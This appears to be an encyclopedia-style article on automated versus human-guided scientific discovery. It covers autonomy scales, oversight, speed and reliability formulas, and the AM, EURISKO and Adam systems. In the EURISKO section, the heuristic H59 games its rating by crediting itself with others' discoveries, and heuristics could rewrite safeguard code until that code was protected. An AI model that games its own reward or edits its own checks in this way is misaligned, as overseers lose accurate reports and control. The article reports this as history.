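# Man-in-the-loop knowledge creation and fully automated machine discovery

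## Three ways of producing knowledge and how to compare them

Knowledge creation means producing claims that are new and have passed some check. For most of history, people did all of this work. Computer programs now do parts of it in mathematics, chemistry, biology, materials science and artificial intelligence (AI) research, and sometimes a program does most of a project without anyone overseeing the individual steps.

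King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the ambition to automate scientific discovery to DENDRAL, a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s whose program worked out the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometry data. A later program, BACON, searched numerical data for equations and rediscovered the forms of well-known scientific laws. Both programs worked on existing data, but from 1990 AI programs also began to control laboratory equipment. In the 2020s, large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text that can write prose and computer code) became the core of agents, which are systems that plan, use tools and act over many steps.

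*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, counts a project as human-only if people identify the problem, design and run the experiments, weigh the evidence and decide when a claim is ready, whatever software they use. In fully automated discovery, a machine carries out every step from the hypothesis to the checked result. This definition doesn't specify who chose the question, so anyone claiming full automation needs to say who chose it. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, use a stricter standard under which the machine must also select the problem. By that standard, they reject AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GNoME, which proposed millions of crystal structures. In both cases, researchers specified the objective, defined success and interpreted the results.

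In a human–machine system, which lies between the two, people and machines each do part of the work to produce a result. Even systems that their makers present as autonomous are usually of this kind. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) read the full papers behind 24 working research systems and found disclosed human involvement in 21 of them, if only to supply the topic or a template.

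### The steps of research

A research project has at least six steps. A person or machine chooses the question, forms a hypothesis, tests it (by an experiment, a computation or an attempt at a proof), interprets the outcome, checks whether the result holds, and communicates it. The order is not fixed, because a failed check sends the work back to an earlier step. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) instead divides biomedical research into nine tasks, including ethics approval and permits, and classes only one, running experiments, as physical.

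A project can automate some of these steps and leave others to people. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a chemistry experiment divided this way. The goal was to find the best oxidant for a reaction and the amount to use, with an instrument that separates a mixture and weighs its components. Researchers approved the limits of the campaign and started it. Within those limits, an AI agent chose which samples to measure and in what order, read the spectra, flagged wells where the transfer of a sample had failed, and named the best oxidant and amount. The agent had no direct access to the instrument, and ordinary laboratory software validated and logged each of its requests. A separate calculation from the same signals then reproduced the agent's ranking. Calling the whole experiment "autonomous" or "supervised" would hide most of this division between the researchers, the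 agent and the separate check.

The same person or machine can also do different things within one step. *A Survey of Human-AI Collaboration for Scientific Discovery* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 papers and distinguishes four roles that either scientists or AI can hold: the informer condenses data, the explorer proposes candidates, the evaluator judges them and the controller keeps the process on course. A common pairing at the hypothesis step is an AI explorer with a human evaluator, as when a model generates candidate drug molecules and chemists judge whether they can be made. The survey excluded fully automated algorithms, so its counts can't be used to estimate how common collaboration is.

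According to *AutoResearch AI*, literature search, drafting and coding have been fairly easy to automate, while validation, the rejection of weak directions and the final sign-off have been harder. Ding and colleagues find a matching pattern in how well each step can be checked. Checks are strong for coding and execution, because a program either runs or fails to run. They are weakest at the start and end of the process, where somebody must decide what is worth studying and whether a result is real. Even a closed loop, a cycle in which the result of one experiment determines the next without a person carrying the information across, tends to involve people. According to Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues (2026), in *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence*, people still curate the data, set the parameters of the learning process and decide what counts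 as a satisfactory explanation.

### In the loop, on the loop, and AI in the loop

With a human in the loop (older texts say "man in the loop"), the work cannot pass a given step until a person has acted. A human gate is the fixed point at which the person must approve, change or stop the work. A workflow can have one gate or dozens. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), for instance, describes a research pipeline with seven settings, from no human input to approval at every stage.

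With a human on the loop, the machine works by itself while a person watches and can intervene. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) calls this supervisory control and says its appeal is scale, since one person can watch more work than they can approve. The top level of autonomy in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, works this way. An agent plans and runs experiments for hours or days without waiting for input, and the researcher occasionally checks its report and changes the priorities.

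If the person does nothing, work with a human in the loop stops at the approval gate, while work with a human on the loop continues, so its safety depends on somebody noticing a problem in time. A gate can also fail, because a person may approve the work without checking it properly. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) warns that users trust plausible-looking plans too readily, and recommends requiring approval for the irreversible step but not for routine ones. In its collection of agent workflows for software, 36% included human approval, mostly where an action was destructive, cost money or reached outside systems.

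In both arrangements the machine drives the work. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that many systems called human-in-the-loop should be called AI-in-the-loop, because a person makes the decisions and the machine assists. In their example, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury, the software flags that the patient has diabetes, and the physician keeps or changes the prescription. The treatment would still go ahead without the software. A chemist who corrects a computer's proposed synthesis route before starting in the laboratory is also working with AI in the loop.

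Natarajan and colleagues use "human in the loop" more narrowly than the definition above, to mean that the AI decides and people only guide it by labelling data or correcting its output, as with a system that recommends videos. A reader who sees the phrase in a paper therefore has to check whether the person could have stopped the work. Accuracy is a reasonable score for a machine that decides, but a machine that assists should be judged by what it and the person achieve together. An automated task can also be part of work that a person directs. For example, spotting known drug interactions is narrow enough to automate, while the doctor remains responsible for the wider diagnosis.

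Policy documents use the same terms. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI list human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop as ways to secure oversight, and add "human-in-command", in which people decide whether and when to use a system.

### King's levels of autonomy

An autonomy level measures how much of a piece of research was done without human intervention. In August 2026 Ross King, who led the project that built the robot scientist Adam, proposed a single six-level scale to replace several overlapping ones.

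| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no scientific autonomy | Performs only the calculations, searches or transformations that someone explicitly requests | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1: task autonomy | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing data or retrieving literature | Define the task, provide the inputs, interpret the result |
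| 2: workflow autonomy | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the research programme and intervene repeatedly, by selecting, approving or transferring information |
| 3: closed-loop autonomy | Selects and runs experiments, analyses the results and updates a model, within a predefined question and experimental space | Specify the objective, the available actions and the boundaries |
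| 4: research-programme autonomy | Formulates subsidiary questions, generates hypotheses, runs experiments and communicates conclusions within a broad domain | Define the domain; specify high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5: open-ended scientific autonomy | Identifies important problems, creates new concepts and methods, and carries out extended programmes | No intervention in the discovery process |

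Between levels 2 and 3, people stop carrying results from one experiment to the next. Level 3 fits what King calls a self-driving laboratory, which selects, executes and analyses physical experiments within a defined domain. One of his examples is the A-Lab, a robot laboratory for new materials. At level 4 the machine begins to generate its own questions, but only smaller ones within a domain that people have set. King holds that no existing system matches the breadth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist.

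The scale grades only intervention. King lists six things that need separate reporting: how well the system performs, how many domains it covers, how large an operation it coordinates, how often and how badly it errs, how important its discoveries are, and how much harm a failure or misuse could do. He notes that important discoveries can come from level 3 systems, and that even at level 5 the results can be trivial or wrong. A very capable system may also rank low because a laboratory keeps it under close supervision for safety or legal reasons.

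Other scales use different criteria. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) grades an agent by the outermost feedback loop that it can reliably close with no mandatory human checkpoint inside. The levels in *AutoResearch AI* depend on who verifies the work, and those of Ding and colleagues depend on whether results feed back into the next step. The same system can correctly receive very different grades on different scales. The AI Scientist, which takes machine-learning research from the idea to a written paper, gets level 4 from Ding and colleagues because its results feed into further runs, but level 2 from *AutoResearch AI* because people still have to judge whether its output is valid. Grading is also uncertain within one scale. When a second person re-coded ten systems for Ding and colleagues, the two coders agreed on the autonomy level in only half of them, although the second coder had read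 only the abstracts.

Three facts about a project stay the same whichever scale is used: who chose the question, who produced the result and who checked it. These facts are also directly relevant to oversight, speed and reliability, the three measures for comparing ways of producing knowledge.

### Oversight

Oversight is people's ability to understand, correct and stop the work, and to answer for its result. No single number measures it. The number of approvals is a poor measure because approving ten routine steps may give less control than approving one irreversible step.

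Understanding depends on records. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems and found that code had been released for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%. Records should also cover human interventions. *MatHarness* (2026), which describes an agent for computational materials science, sorts these interventions by role instead of only counting them. Its categories include writing the initial specification, correcting a local fault, banning or requiring a particular method, settling a conflict that the system could not resolve, and deciding to stop or redirect the project. In a simple count, fixing a crashed program and choosing the method would each be one intervention, although only the choice of method shapes the scientific result.

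People's ability to correct or stop a machine depends on what the machine has the power to do. In the oxidant experiment, the agent could not change the limits of the campaign or reach the instrument directly, so part of the control came from how the laboratory was built rather than from people watching. People still answer for the result, the last part of the definition, at every level so far. Even the fully autonomous level in *AutoResearch AI*, which no current system has reached, keeps institutional oversight and audits after the fact.

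### Speed

Speed is the time from a question to a checked result. Generating a candidate answer takes only part of that time, and the remaining steps set an easily derived limit on speed.

Suppose a project used to take a time T. A share h of that time stays human, and it takes hT as before. The rest, (1 − h)T, now runs s times faster and takes (1 − h)T/s. Dividing the old time by the new gives

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

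As s grows without limit, the second term vanishes and the speed-up approaches 1/h. If, to use invented numbers, people keep a fifth of the original time (h = 0.2) and machines do the rest 50 times faster (s = 50), the project finishes about 4.6 times faster. The speed-up can't exceed 5, however large s is. Doubling s to 100 raises it only to about 4.8, while halving h to 0.1 with s still at 50 raises it to about 8.5.

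Engineers call the formula Amdahl's law, and it comes from a 1967 argument about computers with many processors. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies it to chip design. If writing the candidate design takes 20% of the time, an AI does that part 20 times faster, and nothing else changes, the whole job speeds up by a factor of only 1.235.

The derivation assumes that the steps happen one after another. If people check the first results while the machine produces the next, the calendar time depends on the longest chain of steps that must wait for each other, and the total can fall further than the formula allows. The derivation also assumes that the project must complete every task on a fixed list in full. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) relaxes this second assumption and lets more of one kind of work partly make up for less of another. With unlimited computing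 power, the ceiling on research becomes 1/h^(1/(1 − σ)) times what people achieve alone, where h is the share of tasks that only people can do and σ measures how well tasks replace each other. For h = 0.2, the ceiling is 5 when σ = 0, as before, and 25 when σ = 0.5. The ceiling is still finite, but it now also depends on σ, which a laboratory can't simply read from its timesheets.

An objection in the opposite direction is that the human part may grow with the amount of work the machine does, rather than being a fixed amount done once. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) models a task as a series of decisions, some fraction of which are new enough that the machine cannot guess what the person wants. People must specify those decisions, inspect the output and repair the errors, and the effort each requires rises in proportion to the size of the task. Better agents reduce the human effort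 per decision, but doubling the task still doubles the total human effort. Liang grants that this follows almost directly from the assumptions and names the conditions under which it would fail: automatic checks could replace human inspection, and an agent that learned during the task could need less and less instruction.

Estimates from actual research are rougher. From a review of published speed-ups, Hebenstreit and colleagues conclude that current general-purpose AI could make biomedical research about twice as fast, and that future systems might speed up physical tasks by a factor of up to 25 and cognitive tasks by a factor of up to 100. The underlying studies measured different things in different ways, and eight senior researchers consulted by the team doubted that designing and running experiments would speed up that much. The formula shows how strongly the overall speed-up depends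 on the work that is not accelerated. If, again only for illustration, a project is half physical and half cognitive work and reaches both of the future maximums, it runs 40 times faster. If 5% of the original time is not shortened and the rest is split as before, the factor drops to about 14.

The share h has to include waiting, so that unchanged 5% need not be anyone's working time. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman points to legal agreements between universities, approvals for access to protected genomic data, the hiring and training of scientists, and peer review, and argues that AI currently improves almost none of them.

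### Reliability

Reliability is the share of results presented as correct that actually are correct. It depends on how good the results are before review and on how well the review separates correct results from incorrect ones.

Let p be the share of results that are correct before review. A reviewer, human or machine, passes a correct result with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. The accepted results then consist of pa correct ones and (1 − p)b wrong ones, so

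reliability = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 300 of 1,000 results are correct (p = 0.3) and a reviewer passes 90% of the correct ones (a = 0.9). If the reviewer also passes 10% of the wrong ones (b = 0.1), 270 correct and 70 wrong results pass, so about 79% of what passes is correct. If the reviewer passes half of the wrong ones (b = 0.5), 270 correct and 350 wrong results pass, and the share that is correct falls to about 44%. The reviewer recognises correct work equally well in both cases, so the fall comes entirely from passing more wrong results.

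When a equals b, the formula reduces to p, so a reviewer who passes right and wrong results at the same rate does not change the share of results that are correct, however long the review takes. Human review alone is therefore not evidence of reliability. The result also depends on how many candidates are correct before review. If only 5% are, then even with the stricter reviewer (b = 0.1) only about 32% of the accepted results are correct. This is a danger for systems that produce many candidates with little effort.

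A second review helps if its errors are independent of those of the first. If two reviewers with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 must both accept a result, the share of accepted results that are correct rises from 79% to about 97%, but the share of correct results that are rejected also rises, from 10% to 19%. Two copies of the same language model, or two people who rely on the same summary, may well make the same mistakes, which reduces or eliminates the gain.

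Long chains of work need a separate calculation because errors accumulate before review. If each step succeeds with probability q and the steps are independent, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability q^n. Liang gives a success rate of only 36.6% for a chain of 100 steps at 99% each. To keep each stretch of work at least 80% reliable, someone would have to check after every 22 steps, or every 223 steps if each step were 99.9% reliable. More reliable machines therefore allow fewer gates, which also lowers h in the speed formula.

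### What it costs to check a result

A verifier is anything used to tell right results from wrong ones, such as a proof checker, an experiment, a software test suite or a human reviewer. Verifiers differ greatly in how long they take and in how much a pass establishes. Bisht and colleagues compare three, and the differences explain much of why automation has gone further in some fields than in others.

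| Verifier | Time for an answer | What a pass establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Seconds | Every step of the formal proof is valid | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
| Simulation of a material | Hours | A calculated stand-in for stability is favourable | Whether anyone can make the material |
| Laboratory synthesis | Up to months | Something physical has formed | What the measurements of it mean |

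A proof checker is quick because everything it needs is in the text. In Lean, a programming language and proof checker, the proof is code, and the computer tests each inference against fixed rules, so persuasive wording cannot get a false step accepted. But as Ding and colleagues point out, a formal statement may misrepresent the informal claim it is supposed to capture, and the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A person who can read both versions still has to compare them.

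Simulation takes more computing time, and it answers a narrower question than the one the researcher has. To judge whether a new material would be stable, chemists often use density functional theory, which approximates the behaviour of electrons. The calculation takes hours and describes a model of the material, and there can be a large gap between that model and a real material. Of the 2.2 million crystal structures that GNoME predicted, other researchers had independently made 736 by the time of publication, according to Bisht and colleagues. That does not show that the rest were wrong, since nobody had tried to make most of them. Few such trials are done because they are expensive.

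A synthesis takes longest because physical processes limit its speed. Somebody has to obtain the ingredients, find conditions under which they react, repeat failed attempts and then measure the product. The result still needs interpretation, because it isn't a simple yes or no. For example, an electrical measurement of a battery material combines the behaviour of the bulk, the boundaries between its grains and the electrodes, and telling them apart takes experience.

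Verification affects both formulas. A fast and strict verifier brings b close to zero and takes checking out of the human share h, so speed and reliability can rise together. If the verifier is slow, researchers must either wait for the real test, which limits speed, or let more wrong results through by using a quicker substitute, such as a simulation, a reviewer's impression or a language model's assessment of its own work. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that AI will accelerate disciplines at different rates, depending on how far each can remove its validation bottlenecks. AI may itself ease some of these, such as the search for suitable patients for a clinical trial, but the trial must still be carried out in full.

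## AM and EURISKO: discovery programs steered by their author

The first discovery programs relied on people for their knowledge or their data. DENDRAL combined chemists' rules for reading mass spectra with a search through possible molecular structures. The Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that chemists had published supposedly complete lists of the ways to arrange the atoms in certain formulae, and that DENDRAL often found arrangements they had missed. A successor, Meta-DENDRAL, learned from examples the rules for interpreting spectra. King counts it among the earliest cases of a machine inferring scientific rules from data.

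BACON searched tables of measurements for ratios, products or differences that stayed constant from row to row. If the pressure of a gas times its volume always gives the same number, for instance, that constant product is Boyle's law. But people had selected the measurements, so they had already chosen pressure and volume as the quantities to compare.

In his doctoral thesis, *AM*, Lenat (1976) gave his program AM the open-ended task of developing new concepts in elementary mathematics, with no data to explain and no theorem to prove.

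### How AM chose what to do

AM stored each concept as a frame, a record with about 25 slots, including ones for its definition, examples, generalisations and a number for its worth. Lenat supplied 115 concepts, mostly about sets and operations on sets, and left most of their slots empty. He gave the program no concept of number or proof. He also supplied about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was that if a concept has very few examples, a less restrictive version may be more interesting.

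A task for AM was to fill in or check one slot of one concept. Thousands of such tasks were possible at any moment, and AM considered only those for which some heuristic had supplied a reason. It kept them on an agenda, ordered by an estimate of how interesting each would be. Every reason had a rating R, and AM calculated the priority of a task from

priority ∝ √(R₁² + R₂² + …) × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C)

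where A is the worth of the kind of action, F that of the slot and C that of the concept. Because the ratings are squared before they are added, one reason rated 200 counts for more than two reasons rated 100, which together come to about 141.

AM took the task at the top of the agenda and ran the heuristics attached to that task's concept and to the concept's generalisations. These heuristics could fill slots, create a new concept or add tasks to the agenda. The task's priority also determined how much computing time and memory it received. When either ran out, AM moved on to the task then at the top.

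The exact order of tasks mattered less than this description suggests. When Lenat made AM pick at random from the top 20 tasks, it took only about three times as long to reach its major discoveries. But its behaviour looked far less sensible to a person watching, because it kept dropping subjects halfway and returning to them later.

### From sets to prime numbers

Lenat's task-by-task record of one run shows how AM reached the prime numbers. The program looked for pairs of equal structures and found very few, so it generalised equality, and one of the results was the relation "same size". It then applied Canonize, an operation Lenat had supplied, which converts structures to a standard form so that any two of the same size become identical. The standard form was a bag, a collection that may contain repeats, filled with copies of a single mark. Every structure with three elements, for example,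 became a bag of three marks. These bags behave like the natural numbers, and the person at the terminal named them "Numbers".

AM multiplied two bags by replacing each member of the first with the whole of the second and pooling the contents, so three marks and four marks gave twelve. Another heuristic was to look at the inverse of an interesting operation. The inverse of multiplication lists all the bags of numbers greater than 1 whose product is a given number. For 12 these are (12), (2 6), (2 2 3) and (3 4). AM derived the divisors of a number from this operation.

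Another heuristic is to study the extreme cases of a function, so AM sorted numbers by how many divisors they had. It found no numbers without divisors, and only the number 1 had a single divisor. Many numbers had two. Those with three were all perfect squares whose square roots had exactly two divisors. For example, 49 has the divisors 1, 7 and 49, while 7 has only 1 and 7. In another published excerpt, this unexpected connection raised the rating of numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600, and the user named them "Primes". AM then conjectured that every number greater than 1 is the product of exactly one bag of primes, but it had no means of proving this.

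Lenat says that his reported discoveries come from "totally unguided runs". He evidently means only that nobody chose the direction, because the record of this run shows that AM got three algorithms from the user, for square roots, the inverse of multiplication and divisors. Lenat also selected the run, which he calls better than average and perhaps the best overall, so the record does not show how AM usually performed.

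By Lenat's count, AM defined about 200 new concepts. He judged about 130 acceptable, including about two dozen significant ones, and called the other 60 or 70 "real losers". One of AM's best ideas was to study numbers with unusually many divisors, the opposite extreme from primes. Lenat worked out a small theory of them by hand and later learned that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915.

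### EURISKO and heuristics about heuristics

AM's results got worse as it moved away from its starting concepts, because it still used heuristics written for them. Lenat conceived EURISKO in 1976 to find new heuristics as well as new concepts. It stored each heuristic in its own frame, so a heuristic could examine and change other heuristics the same way it changed a mathematical concept.

In one case, the heuristic H12 had often succeeded, so EURISKO applied another heuristic, which was to generalise whatever works. H12 had several conditions joined by "and". EURISKO made a variant that joined them with "or", which was therefore considered much more often but was useful no more often than H12. EURISKO deleted the variant and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. It tried these rules with limited influence and recorded how they performed. One that survived was never to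 replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

This freedom also produced H59, a heuristic that did nothing useful but received nearly the highest possible rating. Lenat and his colleagues at first couldn't see why it was rated so highly. Whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because heuristics could alter any of EURISKO's code, including ordinary safeguards, Lenat moved part of the code to a protected level that the rest of the system could not modify.

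### The Traveller fleets

EURISKO's best-known results came from a war game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, following more than a hundred pages of rules, and the fleets then fight. Johnson's (1984) journalistic account, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, lists armour, fuel, weapons, engines and guidance computers among some fifty factors in a ship's design. If each factor has about ten possible values, there are roughly 10^50 designs for one ship before the rules exclude any, and a fleet could contain up to 100 ships. Lenat chose the game partly because it had too many possible designs to search systematically and partly because fleet design mattered more than tactics in most battles.

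He prepared the search by adding 146 concepts by hand, describing the weapons, types of damage and rules of battle. He also supplied a starting fleet of 20 large, fairly fast ships, each with one huge weapon. This fleet resembled the ones most human players would bring to the tournament.

EURISKO changed the number of ships, their size and their equipment, discarded illegal fleets and simulated battles between the others. A battle took between 2 and 30 minutes. The program then compared the winning fleet with the losing one and wrote rules that would have favoured the winner. If several rules fitted the result, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. At first the changes were random, but the surviving rules increasingly determined which changes it tried.

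Over many battles, EURISKO's designs came to favour armour over speed and many small missiles over a few huge weapons. Other features began as accidents. In one simulated battle, the losing side survived because its last ship, a lifeboat, was too small and agile to hit. EURISKO made it a rule to include one such ship, then searched for a ship that could hit an enemy's lifeboat, even if it was useless for anything else. It also found that a hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so it put 101 people on ships that needed 99, which left enough after the first such hit.

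The fleet for the 1981 tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured. In a typical battle against 20 large ships, EURISKO had 81 ships left to its opponent's 15 after the first exchange, and 46 to 1 after the fourth. Most opponents resigned early. In the final, Lenat explained to his opponent that the lifeboat could hold the line while the rest of the fleet withdrew for repairs, as often as necessary, and the opponent surrendered without fighting.

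The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and banned such repairs. Many of the old designs became useless, but a general heuristic from the first year, to prefer nearly extreme solutions to fully extreme ones, still helped. This time most of the ships in EURISKO's fleet were very fast and had no armour, and the fleet won again.

These victories are good evidence that the designs worked in the game. The simulator used the same rules as the real contest, so the test closely matched it. A chemist simulating a new material can't be as sure that the simulation matches reality. But Lenat acknowledges that most of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes in the rules, with little bearing on real ships.

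### What Lenat did each morning

By the time Lenat wrote his account, EURISKO had spent 1,300 hours of computing time on the fleets, running overnight on one or more machines. After about every 12 hours of machine time, Lenat reviewed the results, deleted heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. That comes to roughly 100 reviews. EURISKO favored higher-rated heuristics when choosing what to run, so his rewards also redirected the following night's search.

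Lenat credits EURISKO with all the innovative designs and design rules, and with recognising the importance of most of them. He recognised the importance of the others himself, and caught faulty rules that EURISKO would have wasted a great deal of time on before correcting them. He assigns about 60% of the credit for the win to himself and 40% to the program, and adds that neither could have won alone. These percentages are his own judgement, and he describes no way of measuring them. He also doesn't report a run in which nobody reviewed the heuristics, which would have shown how far EURISKO could get without him.

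### The dispute over AM's results

In a case study of research methods in artificial intelligence, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) objected that the published description of AM does not account for its results. They granted that the program's performance was impressive, but found the techniques behind it obscure. Other researchers cannot build on a program if they don't know which parts produced its results.

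The crucial step in AM's discovery of numbers was Canonize, which Lenat had supplied together with heuristics for using it. If Canonize and these heuristics already contained most of the idea of counting, much of the discovery was his. In his thesis, Lenat defends himself by saying he considered it unfair to add a heuristic that could help in only one situation. In one experiment that supports him, he added points, lines, angles and triangles but no new heuristics, and AM still arrived at the similarity and congruence of triangles. But when he removed the concept of equality from the starting set, AM never reached numbers. So the heuristics were fairly general, but the route to numbers depended on particular concepts that Lenat had chosen.

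The computer scientist Tom Dietterich made a related complaint in an online discussion. He accepted that AM had produced interesting and novel behaviour, but called it a methodological failure because nobody had followed up by studying why it succeeded and failed. This criticism is a little unfair to Lenat, whose thesis includes several experiments of that kind, though he tried AM on a new subject only once.

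Lenat and Brown replied in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, first presented at a conference in 1983 and published again in 1984. They attribute much of AM's success to Lisp, the language in which it stored its definitions, as Lenat also does in his paper on EURISKO. AM made small changes to short pieces of Lisp code, rather than to mathematical ideas directly, and treated each result as the definition of a concept. Its definition of a set of sets, for example, tests whether something is a set and whether each of its members is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gives the definition of a list of lists, which is also a meaningful concept. Elementary mathematical concepts take very little Lisp code to define, so a small change to one definition often produces another useful concept. Seen in this way, Lenat writes, "it appears much more like a fluke that AM worked".

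This explains why AM stopped generating good ideas. Its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and a small change to half a page of code rarely produces anything useful. The same problem arose when Lenat first let heuristics modify each other, since many contained more than a page of code. Results improved after he split each heuristic into many specialised slots and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3.

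The reply answers part of the criticism. The thesis had credited AM's success mainly to the heuristics, and the reply identifies another source, which the experience with EURISKO supports. However, the reply concedes that the original explanation was incomplete, and it does not settle how much of a particular discovery, such as that of numbers, came from the concepts Lenat supplied. Lenat also admits that his conditions for successful machine discovery are circular as an explanation of AM and EURISKO, because he derived them from those programs, so they could be tested only on new subjects. In 1987, Haase wrote in *Discovery Systems* that AM's apparent promise had not been fulfilled.

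### The attribution problem

A person who selects among a program's outputs adds information that the final output does not show. Suppose Lenat reviewed ten new heuristics one morning (the number is invented) and was equally likely to keep or delete each. His choices would pick one of 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets, or ten bits of information, and the next night's search would start from that set. The program would still have generated every heuristic in the set and every ship in the final fleet.

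Choosing which run to publish has a similar effect, as does writing the heuristics beforehand. Lenat recognised the danger from the heuristics in 1976. He proposed counting an idea of AM's as new only if neither the author nor the user had already known it, because the author might unconsciously have built a path to it into the heuristics, and the user might unconsciously have guided the program towards it.

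Human selection affects any prediction of what the program would achieve without the person doing the selecting, or with someone less skilled. It doesn't make the results less correct, and EURISKO's fleets won regardless of who deserved the credit. On King's scale, repeated selection of this kind fits level 2, workflow autonomy, even though the program ran by itself all night.

Each frame in EURISKO had a slot for its creator, either a person or a heuristic, and another for the time of creation. The frame for one weapon, the energy gun, shows that Lenat entered it on 4 June 1981, a month before the first tournament. This record was incomplete, because if Lenat deleted a heuristic, no frame would have remained to show that he had intervened.

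Some later systems log human interventions. The categories in MatHarness, for instance, would distinguish Lenat's repair of a faulty rule from a decision to redirect the search. King now asks for complete provenance, a record of where each part of a result came from. Some papers written by AI agents include statements of what people contributed.

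## Adam and the A-Lab: robots that choose and run experiments

EURISKO's fleets could be tested in simulated battles, but a program that investigates living cells or solid materials needs a laboratory. Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University in Wales built Adam, a robot scientist for yeast genetics, in 2005. In 2023 a group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California reported on the A-Lab, which makes inorganic materials. Both systems chose experiments, ran them and interpreted the results in a closed loop. People checked some of Adam's conclusions and found that most of those were right. The Berkeley group's main claim, that the A-Lab had made dozens of new materials, did not hold up under scrutiny.

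### How Adam formed hypotheses

Yeast cells make the substances they need through a network of chemical reactions. Most of these reactions depend on an enzyme, a protein that speeds them up, and each enzyme is the product of one or more genes. For some reactions in baker's yeast, biologists were confident that an enzyme existed but had not found the gene or genes for it. Adam's task was to find the genes for these enzymes, which biologists call orphan enzymes.

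Adam's background knowledge was a model of yeast metabolism written in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Adam could use this model to predict how yeast would grow without a particular enzyme. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how Adam formed hypotheses. For a reaction with no known yeast gene, Adam looked up genes that encode the enzyme for that reaction in other organisms, then searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. For each close match, it hypothesized that the yeast gene encodes the enzyme. This kind of reasoning, from known facts to a hypothesis that would fit them, is called abduction.

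Adam then used the model to deduce effects it could measure. If a gene encodes the enzyme that makes a certain substance, yeast without the gene should grow poorly, and adding the substance to its food should restore normal growth. Adam could test such predictions on yeast strains from which biologists had deleted single genes.

### Choosing the next experiment

King's team first tried the method on a problem with a known answer. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* describes the task of matching eight yeast genes to their enzymes in the pathway that makes the aromatic amino acids. The robot could add any of nine nutrients, alone or in pairs, which gave 45 options for each gene and 360 possible experiments. Running them all would have taken more than 180 days. The nutrients' prices ranged from 10 to 9,375 units.

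The robot therefore needed a rule for choosing experiments that would rule out many hypotheses at low cost. Sverchkov and Craven (2017), in *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, set out the rule. For each available experiment, the program estimated the total cost of reaching a single hypothesis if it did that experiment next:

expected cost ≈ C + K × (pJ₁ + (1 − p)J₀)

C is the cost of the experiment and K is the average cost of the others. p is the probability of a positive result, which is the combined probability of the hypotheses that predict one. J₁ and J₀ are estimates of how many more experiments the robot would need after a positive or a negative result, respectively.

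The estimate of J comes from information theory. An experiment with two outcomes can at best halve the possibilities, so it takes about two experiments to single out a hypothesis with probability 1/4, and three for one with probability 1/8. In general, a hypothesis m takes −log₂ P(m) experiments, rounded up, and J is the average of these numbers weighted by the hypotheses' probabilities.

In an invented example, four hypotheses are equally likely and each further experiment costs 50 on average. Experiment A costs 30 and splits the hypotheses two against two. One more experiment will then be enough whatever the result, so the expected cost is 30 + 50 = 80. Experiment B costs only 10 but separates one hypothesis from the other three. It has a 1/4 chance of identifying the correct hypothesis and a 3/4 chance of leaving about two more experiments to do, so its expected cost is 10 + 3/4 × 2 ×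 50 = 85. The program would choose A, even though it costs three times as much as B. If A cost 40, the program would choose B.

The result then changes the probabilities. After the even split, two hypotheses drop out and the probability of each of the others rises from 1/4 to 1/2. The program repeats the calculation with these new values.

In tests on genes with known functions, this rule did better than choosing experiments at random or always choosing the cheapest. According to Sverchkov and Craven, it also did about as well as graduate students in biology and computer science, in both cost and number of experiments. But for five of the eight genes, even a perfect choice of experiments would have left two to four candidate enzymes, because the nutrients needed to tell them apart weren't available.

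When the team published this work in January 2004, King told Process Engineering (*Robot baker*, 2004) that there was "no human intellectual input" in designing the experiments or interpreting the data, but added that the problems were relatively simple. People had chosen the pathway, the genes and the nutrients.

### What Adam found and what people did

The full version of Adam began operating at the end of 2005. Its three robot arms moved plates of yeast between a freezer, incubators and measuring instruments. Adam could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, and each usually ran for four days. It estimated the yeast's growth from how much light the culture blocked.

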